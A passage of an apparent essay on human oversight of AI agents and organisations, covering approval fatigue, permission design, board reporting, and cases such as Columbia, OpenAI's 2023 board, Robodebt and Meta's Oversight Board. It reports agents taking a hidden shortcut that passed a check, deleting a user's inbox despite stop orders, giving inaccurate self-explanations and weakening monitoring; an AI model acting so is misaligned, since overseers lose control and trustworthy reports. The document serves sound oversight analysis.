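This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The evidence for fatigue is fairly good. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 34% of the 107 who answered questions about approval requests said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. People probably underreport such lapses. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as help with writing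 essays. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge what search engines gave them. They argue that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Still, people do adapt to some extent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible, but it wouldn't help with report.csv, which looked like a routine file going to an approved person.

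Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better displays will solve the problem, but point out that no display prevents fatigue in a long session. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this point. Volunteers with the two fullest displays made better decisions but found the work much more demanding, so they might also have tired sooner if their sessions had lasted longer than 20 minutes.

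*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, explains why approvers may miss an agent's failures even when they aren't fatigued. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at each stage while still producing something that looks right.

Their best example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents. The agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. It used just one fly instead. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps.

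Few users could do this routinely. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents asked to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. Examples like these show that an approver may need to know how the agent got to a step before she can judge it, though they can't show how often agents fail in hidden ways.

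### Three questions for any approval job

A checker can start by asking whether the approver has evidence other than the agent's own account. Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their actions are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic designed its automated checker so that it never sees the agent's explanations, in case they lead it to a bad decision. They can lead a human approver to one too. She may find an explanation useful, but she also needs an independent record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues designed a display in which a separate recorder supplies the facts and the approver can open the entries behind each statement.

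*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the change an agent intended alongside the change it made, and testing whether they understand what they see. For example, a checker could ask a reviewer to predict what a command will do, then run it on a copy of the system and compare the result with her prediction.

The checker should next find out whether the approver can undo the action. If she wrongly approves an edit to a document, she can restore an earlier version, if the office keeps one and the agent can't delete it. She can't take back a message that someone has already read. She may also be unable to stop the agent partway through. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. The checker should therefore run a stop drill on a copy,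 as for any other automated system.

The number of requests per hour also affects whether a person can judge them all. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that he would otherwise have to click something every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time to judge a request with the best display was 33 seconds. At that rate, he would need 3.3 hours to judge an hour's requests, while 20 requests would take him 11 minutes.

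People who get too many approval requests tend to switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the users had let the agent act without asking.

### Choosing what to ask about

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent interruptions and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. But an organisation doesn't have to treat every action the same way.

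Suppose the example office uses an agent to answer claimants' letters. The agent makes 1,200 requests in a six-hour day, and one employee has to approve them, which gives her 18 seconds for each. The office could divide up the requests like this:

| Action | Requests a day | Can the office undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file of the claimant who wrote | 1,000 | There is nothing to undo | Allow in advance, but block other people's files |
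| Edit the case notes | 170 | Yes, if it keeps earlier versions | Review a sample afterwards |
| Send a letter or change bank details | 30 | Often not | Ask every time |

The employee could then spend nine minutes on each of the 30 remaining requests, which would take four and a half hours. In the last 90 minutes she could check 30 of the edits at three minutes each. The letters still need care because a harmless reading step can lead to a harmful sending step, as in the invoice example. Each request to send a letter should show which records the agent used.

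Another way to ask less often is to have people approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands, though the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems, because they may reject many plans just because they prefer a different approach. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so the office would still need to ask before anything irreversible.

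Limits set in advance work only if they decide whether an action is allowed. Yan had one group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% among people who were asked about each action. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because participants approved them when asked. Yan can't say why they approved so many, but they may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger.

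The result is a reason to be cautious about choosing "ask", not about setting limits. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped every unwanted action of that kind without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. An office that knows what its agent is for can probably set firmer rules than people guessing about an imaginary day. Software outside the agent then has to enforce those rules, because the researcher with the inbox had also set a limit and the agent ignored it.

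Reviewing work afterwards lets people see the whole job, and 52% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they do this. It suits edits that the office can reverse, but it comes too late if the agent has sent a letter containing someone else's medical details. The fruit-fly case also shows that a reviewer who reads only the result can miss a bad method. Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring that people relied on, so the office should keep its records where the agent can't alter them.

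*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that some actions that are hard to undo or affect many people should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record, because a single mistake would do too much harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated check can also run on these actions, so the approver doesn't have to be the only safeguard.

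With 30 requests a day instead of 1,200, the office could also insert an occasional fake request containing an error to test whether the approver catches it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when an approver misses one of these errors, the employer can respond with a break, a period of other work, or retraining.

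## Checking boards and internal safety teams

The example office has a board that meets four times a year and reads papers prepared by the head of the office. Its members never see a claim. They get most of their information from the managers they oversee, who could lose their jobs over it. Their powers are also less precise than a reviewer's. They can delay or refuse a plan, and they can hire or dismiss the head of the office.

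A board can be badly informed even if no manager lies to it. Everyone who passes on a report shortens it, often by cutting the doubts. Suppose a reviewer's warning has to go through her team leader, the manager, the head and whoever compiles the board papers, and each of them passes on 80% of such warnings. The board then hears only about 41% of them (0.8^4). If the board also talks to reviewers privately, and would hear half of the warnings that way, the total rises to about 70%. A mediocre second channel can therefore still be worth having. This calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently, which may not be true, since reviewers who are afraid of the head may keep quiet in both.

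### Four checks

To check a board, a safety team or any other body that watches an organisation:

1. List the facts that must reach it whether or not management wants them to.
2. Take one recent serious incident and find out when the body learned of it, and from whom.
3. Find the last time the body stopped something, and what happened afterwards.
4. Find out who sets its budget, its members' pay and their appointments.

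For the example office, the list might include the number of wrongful stops reversed on appeal, any fault that affected more than 100 claims, and any complaint from a reviewer about pressure to confirm flags. Each item needs to reach the board by a route that the head doesn't control. For instance, the appeals tribunal could send its figures straight to the board.

The incident should be one that the checker can date from emails and minutes, because people tend to remember having known things earlier than they did. Here is an invented trace of a faulty software update:

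| Date | Who learned of the fault | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Nobody | The supplier installs the update |
| 4 March | A reviewer | She finds the same mistake in several files |
| 9 March | The manager | The reviewer emails him |
| 16 March | The head of the office | The manager raises it at a meeting |
| 15 June | The board | The quarterly papers mention "a software issue, now resolved" |

The board learned of the fault after 105 days, and the head had known for 91 of them. A rule requiring the head to tell the board about such faults within two days would help far more than training reviewers to speak up sooner.

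The third check needs care for the same reason that a low override rate does. A board that has never stopped anything may have excellent managers, or managers who drop any plan they expect it to refuse. The checker should also look for plans that changed after the board asked questions. Whether the board's decisions were followed matters just as much. Refusing to extend the software to disability claims achieves nothing if the head goes ahead anyway with a "pilot".

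Nearly every internal overseer is paid by the organisation it watches, and that can't be avoided. But it matters whether the person who sets the overseer's budget is also the one whose plans it might block.

### NASA before the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a briefcase-sized piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

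The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had less authority than the agency claimed. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this "did not reflect reality".

Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after launch. The film didn't show whether it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The investigators counted three separate requests, none of which produced pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, asked who needed the pictures, could not identify a formal requirement for them, and dropped the matter. But the engineers could hardly have shown that they needed pictures without evidence of damage, and they wanted the pictures to get that evidence. The investigators pointed out that the engineers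 had to prove the flight was unsafe, whereas NASA normally expected them to prove that a flight was safe.

Safety representatives attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings. They could have taken up the engineers' case, but they stayed passive. The investigators called this "silent safety", a phrase from the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. They blamed budget cuts that had left the safety organisation short of people, independence and authority. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was meant to check it. NASA's headquarters had its own safety office, but it had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

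Of the four checks, NASA would have done rather well on the one about the date of the incident, since its managers heard about the foam strike within days. But they didn't properly hear that the engineers considered their own analysis too uncertain to rely on without pictures. This is a reason to trace the doubts about an incident as well as the incident itself.

NASA had recently shown that it could stop flights, grounding the entire shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002 after an inspector found tiny cracks in the metal liners of fuel lines. But anyone could look at those cracks, while finding out whether Columbia's wing was damaged took extra effort. Foam had also come off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, which made the managers' confidence more understandable than it looks in hindsight.

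The fourth check is the one NASA would clearly have failed. Anyone could have carried it out years before the accident by reading the budget. The investigators' recommendations focused on this weakness. They wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own money and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. They also wanted an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to rule on any exception to the technical requirements.

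It is less certain that better oversight would have saved the crew. The investigators thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if managers had understood the damage early in the flight. Sharp enough pictures might have led managers to understand it in time.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

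Several of those involved have since testified in a lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought over its shift towards profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She said the directors dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than any single act.

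Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified to growing doubts that the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the commercial business, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists a deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags for the board and says that Altman misled one director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

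Altman denied the central charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. It also counts in his favour that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, without expecting it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. Still, a board meant to oversee the release of AI should probably be told about a public release before it appears on Twitter.

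OpenAI's official account comes from its March 2024 summary of a review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached these conclusions.

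The trial didn't settle whether Altman told the board enough, either. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about OpenAI's mission and money.

Even by Altman's account, the board had no dependable way of learning things he didn't tell it. The complaints that led to his dismissal came from inside the company. Toner said the process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and himself a director, approached her with serious concerns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had concerns, and testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been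 thinking about the problem for about a year before the dismissal. If a rule had required certain facts to go to every director, their disclosure would not have depended on when he felt ready to raise them.

The reversal shows that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive means little if the staff and investors would rather follow him. It doesn't prove that the board's authority was worthless, as people often claim, because the directors gave almost no public explanation. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. A board with a documented case might have held out longer, though nobody can know. A checker can ask a board what it would publish on the day it dismissed the chief executive. If it has no evidence it could publish, its power to dismiss is weaker than its rules suggest.

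Dismissal was also an extreme response to a lack of information. A board that can delay a single product or demand a single document has milder measures to try before relations break down completely.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have set out what directors must do to stay informed. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's supreme court later said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

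Shareholders rarely win these cases. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. For two decades companies could usually get such suits dismissed early.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made this harder. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors ever heard of them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to food safety regulation and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because neither amounted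 to a system for informing the board about food safety, which the company depended on to survive.

The *Boeing* ruling of 2021 applied the same reasoning to the two crashes involving MCAS, the flight software described earlier. The shareholders alleged that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that managers decided for themselves which safety matters to raise. Employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the board treated it largely as a public relations and legal problem. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

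Both rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true, and neither case went to trial, so they don't establish what the directors knew. But they provide a good minimum checklist for anyone checking a board: somebody is responsible for the organisation's most dangerous risk, the board discusses that risk at fixed intervals, and some reports reach the board without management choosing to send them.

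The duty gives the public limited protection. Shareholders enforce it on the company's behalf, so people injured by the company's products can't use it unless they own shares. Directors who set up a reporting system and read the reports also meet the duty, even if they then make a terrible decision in good faith.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company alongside shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors more freedom to put safety first, but it also makes their decisions harder to challenge. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors of another public benefit corporation under a rule that protects directors' decisions about how to balance these interests. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary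 Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the rule protects a decision only if it is informed and disinterested, among other conditions. The case wasn't about reporting systems, but a board that knows nothing about a model's dangers would presumably struggle to argue that its decision to release the model was informed.

### Effective challenge

American bank regulators have a more practical test. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Such a challenge depends on three things:

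- Incentives: the challengers are separate from the people who built the model, and their pay and the bank's culture reward them for finding faults.
- Competence: they have the technical knowledge to do it.
- Influence: they have enough authority, standing and support from senior managers that somebody acts on what they find.

This nearly matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for overseers, but influence includes standing and support as well as written powers. NASA's safety staff could attend any meeting but lacked influence in this sense. OpenAI's directors also lacked it in the four days after they dismissed Altman.

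On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the OCC, replaced SR 11-7 with *SR 26-2*, which tailors the guidance more closely to each bank's size and risks. *SR 26-2* still treats "effective challenge" as part of sound practice, so regulators still expect someone at a bank to challenge a conventional credit model. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an agent that handles customers' accounts, as "novel and rapidly evolving", and American Banker observes that bankers must now work out many questions about these systems for themselves.

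None of this was ever binding on AI companies, which aren't banks. It is still worth borrowing because it covers pay and standing, which company rules seldom mention.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company in November 2026, has given partial control of its board to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing for the share sale, the Trust has general authority to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the three remaining directors.

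The Trust does well on incentives because its trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, a point Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, had joined. The trustees also choose their own successors. However, the founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

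The trustees' competence is more doubtful. The other three sitting trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat is empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). All three are impressive people, but none made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees can ask experts, provided that they choose the experts themselves.

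The Trust has used its power to appoint directors. When it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. By October one of the Trust's seats was vacant again, and its appointees were only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The share sale may have changed that rule. Because a vacancy can end an overseer's majority without a vote, a checker should count the filled seats as well as the seats a document promises.

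The Trust's control over one of its four seats is also limited. If the Trust picks a particular "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. If the Trust lost that vote, it would be sure of only three directors out of seven. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This arrangement is understandable, since a handful of trustees could make a mistake too, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a board needs its staff. But employees who own shares may not be neutral about a decision that would delay a profitable model.

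The trust agreement isn't public, so it is hard to establish what else the Trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. loops found no such provision in the charter before the share sale, and inferred that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

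There is no public report of the Trust removing a director or blocking a decision, but that may mean that it has never needed to. It would be more revealing to apply the second check and find out when the trustees learned of Anthropic's latest serious safety incident, and whether they heard about it from the company or from the news. It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach the board. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for this in the prospectus. If he is right, the Trust could influence a release only indirectly, by replacing the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. By that time the model might have been in use for months.

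### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The agreement also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to require changes to safety procedures. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

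On paper, this power is much more useful than the one the board had in 2023. The committee can stop one model without removing the chief executive, so employees would have less reason to revolt. A state official is also a party to the agreement, which makes it harder for OpenAI to drop the arrangement quietly.

Unless the committee intervenes, management decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to learn of a problem early enough to step in before that decision. Its first priority should therefore be to learn of any disagreement between the advisory group and Altman, and the group should report it to the committee directly. If the committee hears of a disagreement only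 from the person who overruled the group, its position is worryingly similar to the 2023 board's.

Its members look competent. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who sits on the foundation's board but not the commercial board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can at least hear what managers tell the other directors. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

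No public record shows that the committee has ever halted a release under this agreement. Aprill notes that companies don't have to disclose much about their governance, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the committee had quietly delayed several models or approved every one. OpenAI could clear this up without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed in a year, and how many it delayed or changed.

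### The safety teams promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. In December they agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

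Monitoring would give the team information, but the commitment as Stan lists it does not mention a power to delay a release, a budget, or anyone outside management to whom the team would report. At least some of these companies already employ people to assess their models, so a company could probably meet the deadline by renaming an existing group.

OpenAI's history shows why the budget matters. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. This is only Leike's account, but a safety team that has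 to ask managers for computing power each time depends on them much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money.

The teams don't exist yet under the accord, so no incident or past refusal can be used to test them. In January, anyone can still check the fourth item by asking who appointed the team's leader, who can dismiss that person, and who decides how much computing power the team gets. The new board committees could ask too. They could also meet the team's leader without the chief executive present, at their first meeting and every quarter after that.

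## Checking outside auditors, advisers and regulators

An outsider can criticise an organisation without risking a job there, but may know little about it beyond what its staff choose to show. Suppose a government auditor visits the example office for two weeks a year. She doesn't answer to the head of the office, so she can write what she likes about him. But he decides which files she is given, and perhaps which reviewers are on leave during her visit.

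Whether she can do her job depends largely on four things:

- Records and staff: she can get any document and question any employee without the management's permission.
- Verification: she has a way to find out whether what people tell her is true.
- Publication: she can publish her findings, including the fact that someone refused her a document.
- Action: somebody has to act on her findings, or at least answer them by a fixed date.

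Suppose the office tells her that reviewers open every file, but they skip one in ten. If she picks 30 confirmed claims at random from the payments system and checks each one in the access logs, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one unopened file (1 − 0.9^30). If the head picks the 30 claims, the chance may be zero. If reviewers skip only one file in a hundred, her chance with 30 random claims is 26%, so she would need a much bigger sample, as with seeded errors.

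### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. Someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work, then nothing during six months on benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight. If they didn't show that the figure was wrong, the department could demand money back.

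A second department, Social Services, administered the welfare legislation. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages like this was unlawful. In January 2017, after many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began looking into the scheme. A royal commission later reconstructed what Social Services told the Ombudsman's staff. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) gives the sequence:

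| Date in 2017 | What happened | What Social Services kept back |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Its officials meet the Ombudsman's staff to discuss the investigation | Any mention of the 2014 advice |
| 19 February | The Ombudsman's staff ask for the legal basis of averaging | |
| 23 February | It replies with new advice that supports the scheme | The 2014 advice, which was attached to a draft of the reply |
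| 24 February | The Ombudsman's staff ask again, after seeing a 2015 document that raises the need for new legislation | |
| 1 March | It sends both pieces of advice and explains that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns | The instructions its lawyers received in 2014 |

The explanation of 1 March was false, because Human Services was averaging incomes in the way the lawyers had rejected. The instructions would have shown this. The Royal Commission also found that the new advice was wrong, and that pressure from a manager had influenced the lawyer who wrote it.

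The Ombudsman's staff eventually had the most important document. Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman* reports that the department never sent it, but the official accounts agree that the department sent it on 1 March. The staff lacked a reliable way to test the explanation that came with it, although they could have demanded the instructions, questioned the lawyers or paid for independent legal advice. The Ombudsman also had legal powers to compel answers and documents, but did not use them. Officials at Human Services thought that the contents of the Ombudsman's report were open to negotiation, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone in the Ombudsman's office had corrected this belief.

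The Ombudsman's April 2017 report gave substantial weight to a letter from the head of Social Services, who said he was satisfied that the scheme met legislative requirements. He didn't know about the 2014 advice and hadn't asked whether any advice existed. Both departments then cited the report, including his letter, to defend the scheme, using their own assurance as if it were independent evidence. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

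On 8 March 2017, two days before the Ombudsman's staff sent out their draft report, a tribunal decided that averaged income could not prove a debt. Human Services didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the decision, and the Ombudsman seems not to have known of it. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

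Investigators disagree about who was dishonest. The Royal Commission found that three officials at Social Services had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined two of them. It concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had misled him intentionally, but found too little admissible evidence to refer her for prosecution. It cleared Catherine Halbert, who had edited the reply of 1 March and may have composed it honestly from the papers and conversations available to her. If she did, a false answer reached the Ombudsman through someone who believed it, and his staff could not have detected it by judging her sincerity.

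The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials be legally required to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, that the Ombudsman have a stronger power to get information, and that the Ombudsman's office log its communications with departments. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, a law strengthening the Ombudsman's powers took effect on 15 February 2025. Mark Dreyfus, then the attorney-general, said the law secured "full, free and direct access to records" and made it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance.

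These changes should make it harder to withhold a document. They would help less when an office is reluctant to use its powers, as the Ombudsman's was in 2017. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a later Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, promised to use all the office's powers where necessary.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The company has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations.

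In 2021 Facebook asked the Oversight Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump but didn't mention cross-check, a system that gave posts by certain high-profile users an extra review before removal. According to the Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, the company brought up cross-check only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation.

The Board then recommended that Facebook publish error rates for cross-check. Facebook declined, saying that its measurement systems weren't designed for the "small number of decisions" involved. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook told the Board that it averaged fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, which is at most about 3.65 million a year. The company pointed out that this is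 small compared with the millions of decisions it makes daily, but admitted that the phrase "small number of decisions" could mislead.

The Board concluded that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", even though the company had fully answered 130 of the Board's 156 questions. It had partly answered 12 and declined 14. These counts leave out anything the Board didn't ask about, and the Board had never directly asked how large cross-check was.

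After the leak, Facebook agreed to give the Board the documents behind the newspaper's reporting and to supply more context in future cases. It also asked the Board to review cross-check. In its review, published in December 2022, the Board found that the programme seemed to serve Meta's business interests more than the company's stated commitment to human rights, and it made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt most of them at least in part.

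The Board's freedom to publish therefore mattered a great deal, because the Board could embarrass the company for withholding information. But it learned the scale of the programme from a newspaper. An outside body that depends on leaks will learn only about the problems that someone is brave enough to leak, so a checker should ask what the body has discovered from records it chose itself.

### England's exam grades

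The External Advisory Group on England's 2020 exam grades had no power to change how the regulator, Ofqual, used its algorithm. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) describes the job of its panel of experts as advising on technical issues. The group's chair, Mike Cresswell, who sat on Ofqual's board, had a little more influence than the other members. Ofqual's *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020) record that on 13 May the board delegated final decisions about the model to one of Ofqual's executives "in discussion with" him. The board decided to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details.

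The group's independence was also in doubt. Ashby and Witherspoon, the president and a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained that it had too few members from outside government who had never worked for the exam regulators. The Society had offered two statisticians, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement that the Society found worrying. Ofqual (2020) replied that the Society had misdescribed the restrictions, and published the agreement.

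Confidentiality can be reasonable while a model is unfinished, since ongoing public comment might alarm students about grades that haven't been decided. But an adviser who can't veto a decision can influence it only through persuasion or publicity, and a strict confidentiality agreement rules out publicity. Publishing the group's advice before results day would have been a sensible compromise. Ofqual could still have rejected the advice, but it would have had to explain why.

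It isn't clear that a stronger group would have prevented the trouble. According to Ofqual, the statistical model was in line with a direction from the education secretary, so some of the most important choices were also outside the regulator's control. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four UK nations used somewhat different models, none of which won public confidence. All four nations reissued grades based on what schools had originally submitted.

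The Office for Statistics Regulation found that more outside technical challenge might have helped, though it acknowledged that time was short. It also noted that hardly anyone had looked at individual students' results before their release, because the regulators expected appeals to catch the mistakes. A small outside group with access to the results could have looked for students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions and warned ministers in advance.

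### A right to records

The United States has a stronger model for an outside check on government. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed independent investigators, called inspectors general, in many federal agencies. An inspector general works inside the agency, which makes it easier to know where to look, but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Act gives inspectors general access to all the agency's records and the power to subpoena documents from outside the government. In most agencies the head can't stop an investigation. The heads of a few, including the Defense and Justice departments, can do so on grounds such as national security, but must then tell Congress.

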